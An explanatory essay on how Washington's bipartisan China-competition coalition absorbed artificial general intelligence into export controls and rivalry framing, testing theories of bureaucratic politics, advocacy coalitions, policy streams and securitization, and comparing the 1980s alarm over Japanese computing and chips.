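# How Washington's China-competition coalition took up artificial general intelligence

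## What happened, and what it means to say a coalition absorbed AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Until about 2022 it was mostly a concern of research laboratories and a few philosophers. Over the next two years it became a serious subject in Washington, where a bipartisan coalition already treated Chinese technology as a security threat and had its own committees, legal powers, budgets and specialists. In the spring of 2023 leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies warned that advanced AI could endanger everyone. By November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China was proposing a national programme to reach AGI first, and much of the binding federal law on advanced AI consisted of export controls aimed at China.

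An established coalition absorbs a new issue when it takes that issue into its own committees, tools and justifications. Saying that the China coalition absorbed AGI means that AGI became part of the competition with Beijing when it could have been handled elsewhere, for instance by a new safety regulator. This is only partly true. Some officials in the second Trump administration doubt that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on advanced AI, which fits poorly with pure competition.

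### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in substance as well as wording. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which tests performance in the labour market more than intellect. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more closely as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Transformer considers it less loaded than the English term because it suggests broad use across many sectors rather than a single moment of arrival.

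Since the autumn of 2026, the word "superintelligence" has also become ambiguous. Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi Jinping had agreed to the word. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports a more guarded position from Beijing, where the foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording. In older technical use, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability. A federal document of late 2026 with the word in its title may concern only today's chatbots, so the word alone is poor evidence that an official believes in AGI.

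The rivalry framing is the view that the main danger of advanced AI is that China gets it first or uses it better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a version of this view in June 2026 (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The two halves of the definition can lead to opposite decisions on the same export licence. According to Transformer, three ideas spread together in policy circles after ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. If all three are true, there is a finish line, and even a short delay to China's laboratories might settle the outcome, so it makes sense to withhold chips at considerable cost to the firms that sell them. Without a finish line, that reasoning is weaker, and winning means that most of the world runs on American chips and models.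 David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, has argued on that basis that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

In the shared-threat framing, advanced AI endangers all countries, whoever builds it. The remedies that follow are tests before release, pauses, and agreements between states, all of which bind American developers as much as Chinese ones. This framing still has advocates in Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (in the older sense).

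Bessent has used both framings. Five months after he named China's progress as the biggest risk, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments should guard against shared dangers and exchange methods for testing models. In the same speech, he said that nobody should harbour illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both remarks. It is therefore safer to classify the argument someone makes for a particular measure than to sort officials into camps.

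Securitization, a term from international relations, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications, along with major policy documents, and concludes that the securitization of AI largely drives talk of an AI cold war. He and Heeks use the term for cases where the threat is another state. Under the broader definition, the extinction warnings of 2023 were also an attempt at securitization, with the technology itself as the threat, so the concept alone can't distinguish the two framings. Securitization also differs from absorption, because a government could accept that AI threatens national survival and assign the issue to a new agency with no responsibility for China policy.

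Whether the rivalry framing describes China accurately is disputed. The critics He and Heeks survey say it exaggerates Chinese capabilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, scholars and former officials against the idea of a zero-sum race. They may be right, but "absorption" refers only to whether the framing prevailed in Washington, which it could do even if it is wrong about China.

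### The coalition

The China-competition coalition consists of lawmakers and officials from both parties, along with think tanks and companies, who treat China's technological rise as a security threat and want to counter it. It has no membership list. Its institutions in Congress include the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, established in January 2023, and the committees that write export-control law. Its outside advisers include the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* covers the "AI tech stack" (the layers of chips, data centres, models and applications), alongside topics such as Taiwan and undersea competition.

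The parties reached this position in different ways between about 2015 and 2020. He and Heeks trace the shift from economic engagement towards balancing against China back to Barack Obama's "Pivot to Asia" of 2011. In 2015 Beijing published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that security officials and critics of China's trade practices could both object to. The first Trump administration called China a "strategic competitor" in its 2017 National Security Strategy. The following year Congress rewrote export-control law in the annual defense authorization act, with votes from both parties. After taking office in 2021, Joe Biden changed much of Trump's foreign policy but kept the premise that China was a strategic competitor.

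The coalition's members agree that China is a threat, but they have never agreed on how to respond. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* describes how Republicans in 2026 used the race with China to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power for data centres. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to oppose the administration's decision to let some less-advanced AI chips go to China. Companies are also divided. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, while the chipmaker Nvidia has fought limits on its sales there.

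The coalition is also distinct from the administration in office. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, wrote a measure that would have put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones. Eastland recalls in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied it out of the defense bill in 2025.

### Chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
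- October 2022: the Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March to May 2023: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asks laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
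- November 2024: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.
- January 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model the same day.

The chip controls came a month before ChatGPT and half a year before the warnings of 2023, so the coalition had its strongest instrument in place before most of Congress had any reason to think about AGI. AGI may still have played a part in the design of the controls, since Transformer reports that worry about it partly drove Biden's policy.

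Much later argument rests on China's 2017 AI plan, but American fear of losing an AI race is a little older. Roll Call quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning at a hearing in autumn 2016, months before the plan existed, against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. Transformer dates the fear to the plan's publication, and reports that the consultancy Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, were soon comparing the moment to the space race. The plan gave people who were already worried a specific document and deadline to cite. Its goal was leadership in AI as a whole, and later Chinese policy has not obviously narrowed to AGI. By Transformer's reading, the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 only promises to "explore development paths" for it. Absence from published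 plans is weak evidence of what a secretive government intends, but Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need.

By early December 2026, the evidence suggested that Congress was tightening policy toward China while the executive branch bargained. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to add three bills on chip sales to China to the defense authorization act, according to people who spoke anonymously to Eastland about private negotiations. Two weeks earlier, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) had called the act's future uncertain because Democrats were about to take both chambers, though Congress has passed such an act every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation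 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief and a longtime advocate of a hard line, said the United States sought "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China.

### Four tests of absorption

Almost everyone in Washington mentions China, so it is easy to claim that almost anything done there about AI shows absorption by the coalition. Four tests make the claim more exact: which bodies have jurisdiction, which legal tools they use, what justification they give, and whom they hear from as experts. Each test has to distinguish AGI from AI in general, because a rule about Chinese chatbots can show that the coalition has taken up AI without showing anything about AGI.

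The test for jurisdiction is who writes the bill or the rule. The three chip bills needed the assent of Senate Banking, which oversees export controls, and that counts in favour of absorption. The Select Committee cannot itself send legislation to the House floor, but it can still have influence by defining a problem before anyone else does. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), produced in November with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), is about Chinese AI models in American businesses. The two chairmen open it by comparing those models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment. A body with real authority over the most capable systems and no mandate concerning China would be evidence against absorption.

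The tools are the easiest test to apply, because statutes and rules leave a text. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, and the pending bills extend them in several ways:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips remotely in data centres elsewhere.
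- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require a means of tracking advanced chips after they leave the country.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on the Dutch and Japanese machines that make chips, first by negotiation with allies and then by applying American rules abroad.

All of this affects China's supply, whereas a requirement to test a model before release affects the American company that built it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed such a requirement. Opponents with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would let China take the lead. A chip bill is only indirect evidence about AGI, because the same chips run advertising systems and image generators. It needs to be supported by something more direct, such as an official's statement that the purpose is to keep China from reaching AGI.

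The evidence on justification is the most plentiful and the least reliable. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, complained in January 2026 that talk of winning the AI race had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the race narrative helps to "unlock" policies that deserve evaluation on their own merits, from faster construction to overriding state laws. One way to test a justification is to remove China from the argument and see whether the measure still has a purpose. A ban on selling chips to China would lose its purpose, while coal plants and quicker permits would largely keep theirs. Supporters of those two measures wanted them before AGI became a concern.

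Who testifies, sits on commissions and gets appointed shows whose expertise has influence. Transformer finds that the influential voices under Biden came from a cluster that included the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the military, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under Trump, more of them came from venture capital and defence technology. But people do not always frame AI as their background suggests. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford before working for a national security commission on AI and then in the White House science office. Transformer, following reporting by WIRED, names him among the officials behind the 2022 chip controls. One could read his career as the China coalition absorbing the safety community, or as a safety researcher using the coalition's tools for his own ends. Transformer discloses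 that its main funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at RAND and the Georgetown centre.

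## How political science explains the absorption of new issues

When a new issue reaches a government, someone is usually already in place to take it up. Political scientists have several accounts of what happens then, most of them drawn from American domestic policy or the Cold War. Because the outcome for AGI is now largely known, a determined reader could make any of these accounts fit it. An account is useful only if it implies something about AGI that could have turned out to be false, and preferably something that the other accounts do not imply.

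Several of these explanations rest on the idea of a policy subsystem, the fairly stable set of officials, lawmakers, experts and interest groups that handles one policy area. Export control had a subsystem in 2022, but AGI did not, so an existing subsystem could take it up.

### Missions and budgets

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, developed the theory of bureaucratic politics from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most fully in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). The usual accounts of the crisis treated each government as a single mind that weighs its options and picks the best. Allison added two other ways to explain the same events. The first looks at organisations and their routines, because leaders can choose only among things that some organisation already knows how to do. China, for instance, could enter the Korean War only because it had a trained army that could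 reach the front. The second looks at the officials at the top, who bargain with each other and tend to see the part of a problem that falls to their own department. Organisations also guard what Allison called their health, which in practice means staff and money. The Air Force protested when John F. Kennedy's first defence budget gave it about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share of the total.

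Halperin argues in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* that what looks like a coordinated attempt to influence another country may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the American government. By this reasoning, a chip rule that seems intended to send Beijing a message might only be a compromise between departments.

Stated reasons are unreliable too. In *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, Gelb and Halperin (1972) include the rule that officials should say what will convince, regardless of what they believe. Their example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. CIA officials assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the exiles could take to the nearby mountains as guerrillas, although fewer than a third had any guerrilla training and a swamp lay between the landing site and the mountains. Similarly, an official who cites Chinese AGI in a budget request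 shows only that he expects the argument to work.

The prediction for AGI is that each agency will describe it as a problem for its existing programmes. The Commerce Department would see AGI as something to license, Pentagon offices as something to buy, and the Energy Department as a job for the supercomputers in its national laboratories. The prediction fails if agencies regularly back responses that leave them with less money or authority, or if officials keep the same view of AGI as they move between agencies. Jason Matheny's career is a good test of this.

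Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that presidents matter far more than Allison allowed. The president appoints the heads of the agencies and chooses whose advice he hears, so agencies make policy on their own only where he is not paying attention. Officials also contradict the theory's best-known maxim, that where you stand depends on where you sit. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives. Routines also cannot explain sudden reversals such as Richard Nixon's visit to China. If Krasner is right, AI policy should change abruptly when a president takes an interest in it, whatever the agencies want. The second Trump administration's decision to let some AI chips go to China would fit this prediction if the agencies in charge of export controls turn out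 to have opposed it.

The theory is also less rigorous than its fame suggests. Allison and Halperin (1972), in *Bureaucratic Politics*, called their models conceptual frameworks and did not claim to have a satisfactory, tested theory. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. Adams (2010), in *The Politics of National Security Budgeting*, points out that the second edition of Halperin's book largely ignores budget processes, which is an odd omission because the theory explains so much by money.

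### Beliefs that bend and beliefs that don't

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith studied coalitions that cut across agencies. In their advocacy coalition framework, which Sabatier set out in the late 1980s and the two developed in *Policy Change and Learning* (1993), a coalition is made up of people who share a set of beliefs about a policy area and work together on it. Its members can include researchers, journalists and lobbyists as well as legislators and officials. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith advised following coalitions for a decade or more, because it is hard to tell a lasting change from a passing one over shorter periods.

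They sorted beliefs by how hard each is to change. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as how to weigh liberty against security, and Sabatier compared changing them to a religious conversion. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to one field and cover how serious the problem is, who causes it and what broad kind of remedy it needs. These usually change only after a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a war or a change of government. Secondary beliefs concern the details of a rule or the evidence on a narrow point, and people give them up fairly easily.

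For the China-competition coalition, the policy core is the belief that China's technological rise threatens the United States and that the government should counter it. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive, or which chips matter most, are secondary. The theory therefore predicts that a member who changes his mind about AGI will keep his position on China and find another reason for it. A senator who decides that AGI is decades away, for example, would still support chip controls, but on the grounds that the Chinese army uses chips. The prediction would be wrong if many members softened towards Beijing because they had come to fear AGI itself, and supported, for example, joint limits on training the largest models. Scott Bessent's speech on shared dangers is a possible example, though as Treasury secretary he speaks for the president and not only for himself.

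This framework can't be tested if an analyst waits to see which beliefs survive and then labels those the core. The analyst can avoid this by identifying the coalition's core beliefs from what its members said before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and only then looking at how they responded to AGI.

### Solutions that wait for problems

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He found that proposals often exist before the problems their backers attach them to. As Washington's concerns changed, advocates of urban mass transit presented it first as a solution to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and later to the energy shortage.

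Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals, revise them and get their colleagues used to them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams. Policy entrepreneurs do this by spending time, money or reputation to attach a problem to a solution they already favour.

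In its strict form, the prediction is that among the proposals in play in 2023, those that had drafts and sponsors before ChatGPT should have got further than those written in response to concern about AGI. It fails if a measure written from scratch for AGI became law while older proposals, equally suited to the moment, stalled. A looser version predicts only that measures passed in the name of AGI existed before anyone in Congress worried about AGI, which is too easy to satisfy because almost every bill has a precursor.

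Transformer reports that worry about AGI partly drove the chip controls of October 2022. If so, some of the officials who designed the controls already had that problem in mind, and the controls may not have been a solution waiting for a problem, though they look like one. Kingdon's theory would then explain how a much wider public later came to think of them as AGI policy too.

Kingdon leaves more to chance than Sabatier does. In Kingdon's account, which solution gets attached to a problem depends partly on who is ready when the policy window opens, so the outcome may have depended on particular people.

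### Claims and audiences

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, gave the theory of securitization its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, calling something a threat to survival is an act with consequences, as making a promise is. They call this act a "securitizing move", and it becomes securitization only when the relevant audience accepts it. The claim must win enough acceptance to make emergency measures defensible, but the government need not adopt them.

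They also listed conditions that help a claim succeed. The claim should have the usual plot of a security argument, with a threat, a point of no return and a way out, and the speaker should have authority. The story of a race to AGI has this plot, since in it the loser can't catch up. The extinction warnings of 2023 have it too, and the heads of the leading AI laboratories had authority on the subject. The plot and the speakers therefore explain little of why the two claims fared differently in Washington, so on this theory the audience must explain most of it.

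*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) makes a similar point about American attempts to present Europe's use of Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. It argues that their success depends on whether European firms, publics and policymakers accept that the threat is real or give more weight to their own good experience with the equipment. The paper, by an independent researcher, is conceptual and does not test this idea.

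For AGI, the theory implies that lawmakers should first have agreed, in hearings and votes, that Chinese AGI threatens national survival, and only then adopted exceptional measures. The October 2022 controls do not fit this order well, because they came before such agreement. A defender could plausibly reply that Congress had already accepted the broader claim about Chinese technology by 2018, when it rewrote export-control law, and that this acceptance extended to AGI. But if AGI needed no securitization of its own, the theory explains the coalition's China policy and little about AGI.

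A paper by Lo, listed for the panel *US-China Tech Race* at BISA's 2025 international studies conference in Britain, combines securitization theory with the advocacy coalition framework to examine how the US government came to treat Chinese health biotechnology as a security threat. Lo places this change in a wider trend of techno-nationalism. If officials treated biotechnology the same way as AI, though it has no end point like AGI in view, then beliefs about AGI may have added less to AI policy than they appear to have.

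### Images and venues

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) explains why American policy stays the same for decades and then changes fast. It does so through an issue's image, meaning how people commonly understand it, and its venue, meaning the institution with authority to decide about it. A venue can be a congressional committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature.

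Nuclear power was Baumgartner and Jones's leading example. In the 1950s most Americans who thought about it associated it with progress and cheap energy, and a single joint committee of Congress both oversaw the industry and promoted it. Critics then drew attention to safety, and other committees, courts and state regulators took an interest. These bodies heard different witnesses, whose testimony damaged nuclear power's image, and the worse image attracted more critics. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. Baumgartner and Jones traced the change by counting hearings and coding the tone of press coverage. People who lose in one venue have a reason to look for a friendlier one, which political scientists call venue shopping.

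The same method would work for AGI. As the image of advanced AI shifts towards a contest with China, hearings and bills should move to the committees that handle foreign affairs, defence and China. Those committees should call more witnesses who talk about a race, which should strengthen the image further. The prediction fails if the image changes but the hearings and bills stay in the same committees. This could easily happen, since members of a commerce or science committee can talk of winning an AI race without giving up any of the committee's jurisdiction.

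### Subsystem shopping in the states

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, extend the idea of venue shopping. When an issue is new and vague, its sponsors can choose a whole policy area for it, along with that area's experts, habits and party divisions. They call this "subsystem shopping". Their evidence comes from state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI did not yet belong to a settled policy area and neither party had a fixed position on it.

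In 2019, Idaho passed the first of the laws they examine, which concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such tools could be racially biased. Opponents, including the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, replied that this was speculative and that the existing bail system was already unfair. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, dropped the requirement that the tools be free of bias, and won unanimous support. One of the bill's main drafters came from a trade group for bail insurers, whose members stood to lose business if courts released more people.

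Illinois and Colorado show what brought the parties back into it:

- In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported this. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report the race of applicants and hires.
- In 2021 Colorado's bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, after insurers and civil rights groups had lined up on opposite sides and no academic had testified.
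- In 2022 Colorado restricted facial recognition with some Republican votes, including those of vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The new bill covered schools as well as the police, and six academics supported it.

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129, in 44 states. Of these, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to do it, with 67 per cent of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus" that would not survive stronger bills. The agreement on China in Congress could have the same weakness, since members agree on the threat but not on the response.

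These results carry over to Congress only in part. The response rate was only about 2 per cent, nobody from California took part, and the case studies leave out bills that failed. More importantly, the laws dealt with bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition, at a time when few legislators had heard of AGI. States also have no export controls or foreign policy, so their legislators could not have linked AI to competition with China as Congress could.

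State sponsors kept AI away from subjects that already divided the parties. The same motive would push sponsors in Congress towards China policy, one of the few subjects on which the parties there agreed. It would not necessarily push them towards defence in general, since 65 per cent of the Democrats in the survey thought that the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, against 29 per cent of the Republicans. The prediction is that sponsors who need votes from both parties will attach AGI measures to China policy, and will move them elsewhere if China policy becomes partisan.

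### The predictions

| Theory | Mechanism | Prediction for AGI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Agencies interpret a new issue through their mission and budget | Each agency describes AGI as a problem for its existing programmes | Agencies back responses that cost them money or authority, or officials keep one view of AGI as they change posts |
| Advocacy coalition framework | Coalition members fit a new issue to their settled beliefs about the field | Members who change their minds about AGI keep their position on China | Many members soften towards Beijing because they fear AGI |
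| Three streams | Policy entrepreneurs attach existing proposals to a new problem while a window is open | Of the proposals in play in 2023, those with drafts and sponsors before ChatGPT get further | A measure written from scratch for AGI becomes law while older, equally suitable proposals stall |
| Securitization | A speaker presents a threat to survival and an audience accepts it | Exceptional measures come after lawmakers accept that Chinese AGI threatens national survival | Exceptional measures aimed at AGI come first, or come without that acceptance |
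| Image and venue | The way people see an issue and the institution that handles it reinforce each other | As talk of a race spreads, hearings and bills move to the foreign affairs, defence and China committees | Talk of a race becomes general while commerce and science committees keep the work |
| Subsystem shopping | Sponsors place a vague issue in the policy area that suits them best | Sponsors who need both parties attach AGI measures to China policy, and leave if it becomes partisan | Sponsors choose China policy when another area offers more support from both parties, or stay after it has split them |

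## The precedent of the 1980s: Japanese computers and chips

In the 1980s many people in Washington saw advanced computing as a contest with Japan. Their alarm began with a Japanese research plan, came to involve the Pentagon, Congress and the chip industry, and had mostly faded by the mid-1990s. Because the episode is over, one can compare what officials feared with what happened.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

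In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project, starting in 1982, to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The earlier generations had run on vacuum tubes, then transistors, then increasingly dense chips. The new machines would have many processors working at once on logical inference, and the ministry hoped they would approach human intelligence.

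Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck visited Japan and warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the country was about to take over artificial intelligence, as it had other American inventions. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to the House science committee and recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, as one body that could respond. DARPA had long funded his own research. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme that followed.

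Robert Kahn, who had run DARPA's computing office since 1979, already believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress after a decade of tight budgets. His request for a large increase in funding reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its project. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 a new draft cited the Soviet Union instead, although the three areas of research were the same. The executive summary of DARPA's final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), justifies the program by the unpredictability of battle and never mentions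 Japan.

Cooper presented Japan as a threat when he spoke privately to members of Congress, though he and Kahn had gone there to see the project and come back sure that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman. He also claimed that he had made the trip to collect material for the argument. The episode is a clear example of Gelb and Halperin's rule that officials say what will convince.

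But others in Washington were already alarmed about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He pointed to what Japan had done to the American car industry and urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Ronald Reagan signed the appropriation that December.

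DARPA may not have needed the threat of Japanese competition to get the money. Reagan was raising defence spending faster than any president had in peacetime, and Cooper thought Congress would pay if it could see a military benefit, so he made Kahn add specific applications. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes each as meant to appeal to one of the services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, and battle management software for the Navy. The vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) running 7,000 rules per second, when existing systems ran 50 to 100.

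DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million in total over five years. If spending had then stayed at $150 million a year, the programme would have cost about $1.3 billion over ten years. Roland and Shiman put actual spending from 1983 to 1993 at $1 billion, and note that the deficit-reduction law of 1985 disrupted the programme.

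Some researchers objected to the technology itself. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of fears of nuclear war, warned that Strategic Computing would lead to weapons that killed without a human decision. Its members also doubted that anyone could write software reliable enough to run a missile defence. At a Senate hearing on Reagan's missile defence plan, Paul Tsongas and Joe Biden pressed Cooper on whether a president would have time to decide anything before the system fired. None of this slowed Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman say the group's opposition improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Most computer scientists welcomed the funding.

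### What the two programmes delivered

By 1992 the Fifth Generation project had built working parallel computers, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. It advanced the study of logic programming, but it failed commercially and produced nothing close to human intelligence. Strategic Computing did not achieve machine intelligence either, but it had some technical successes, and its managers continued the parts that worked under the name "high performance computing".

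Neither government had planned for the personal computer. When Kahn was drawing up his ideas, most computer professionals, including those around DARPA, looked down on personal computers. Companies competing in that market soon spent far more on research than Strategic Computing did, and took computing in directions Kahn had not foreseen.

American officials had treated a Japanese plan as if it were already a capability. They had some reason to, because the same ministry had organised joint research on chips in the late 1970s, and Japanese firms then took much of the world market for memory. But Japanese companies already knew how to manufacture chips well, whereas nobody knew how to build a thinking machine. Whether a foreign plan deserves alarm depends on which of these two cases it resembles, and that can't be determined from its published goals.

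The episode fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs. Kahn wanted more money for his field before he had a Japanese threat to cite, and he kept the research programme when the stated threat changed from Japan to the Soviet Union. But the alarm spread beyond DARPA. Britain, which Japan had invited to take part in the Fifth Generation, responded by starting its own research programme in 1984.

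### Chips as a trade dispute and a security problem

Japan did lead in memory chips. American producers accused Japanese firms of keeping foreign chips out of Japan and of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement under which Japan would monitor export prices. In a side letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's hope that foreign firms would have more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. Reagan decided that Japan was not complying, and in April 1987 he imposed 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools.

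In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, presented the same losses as a military problem. The board reasoned that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, and that this technology relied on the most advanced chips. If American firms stopped making those chips, the Pentagon would have to buy them abroad, which the board called an "unacceptable situation". Its main recommendation was a consortium of industry and government to improve chip manufacturing.

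Chipmakers set up the SEMATECH consortium in August 1987. At the Senate Commerce Committee's request, the Congressional Budget Office analysed the proposal in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (1987). But Congress authorised the money in that year's defense authorization act, and the statute, as printed in the U.S. Code (2015), reserved $100 million of the defence agencies' research funds for the first year. According to the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003), the Defense Science Board's report played an important part in the decision to have the Pentagon pay half the costs. Local interest probably helped in Congress too, since 36 states wanted to host the research centre, as Charles reported in *36 States Bid for Sematech Center*.

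The Pentagon paid $100 million in fiscal year 1988 and a similar amount in 1989, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), and the 14 member companies were to match it. Federal funding was originally planned for five years but continued until fiscal year 1996, when the government paid a final $50 million. In its last report to the Pentagon, SEMATECH (1997) gave the totals as $848 million from the government and $863 million from members. The federal share averaged about $94 million a year.

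American chipmakers overtook their Japanese rivals in world market share in 1992. SEMATECH mostly credited its members' employees for this, but claimed to have turned round the American makers of chip-making equipment. It also counted $34.7 billion in taxes paid by its members as a return on the government's investment, though those companies would have paid a good deal of tax without the consortium. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Federal Research* (July 1992) that the decline in market share seemed to have stopped but that SEMATECH's part in this was unclear.

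### Fairchild and the Exon-Florio amendment

On 23 October 1986, a few weeks after the chip agreement, the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu announced that it would buy Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the founding firms of Silicon Valley. The administration split over the purchase. Officials whom the Los Angeles Times (1987) called "techno-hawks" saw it as part of a Japanese master plan to take over the American information industry, and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige publicly opposed it. White House economists worried about who would finance the national debt if Japanese investors felt unwelcome. The two sides argued in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of officials from several departments. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987, before the committee reached a decision.

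Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil services company Schlumberger, so foreign ownership alone does not explain the objection to the sale. Opponents were worried about Japan in particular, and about its strength in chips.

In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment as part of a large trade bill. According to GAO's *Foreign Investment* (1995), the amendment lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover of an American company if there is credible evidence that foreign control might threaten national security and if other laws cannot deal with the threat. Reagan delegated the reviews to the committee that had argued over Fairchild. Before its 1995 report, GAO had found that the committee did not analyse foreign investment by industry and could not review investments in start-ups, because the law covered only mergers with and acquisitions of existing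 businesses.

### Japan then and China now

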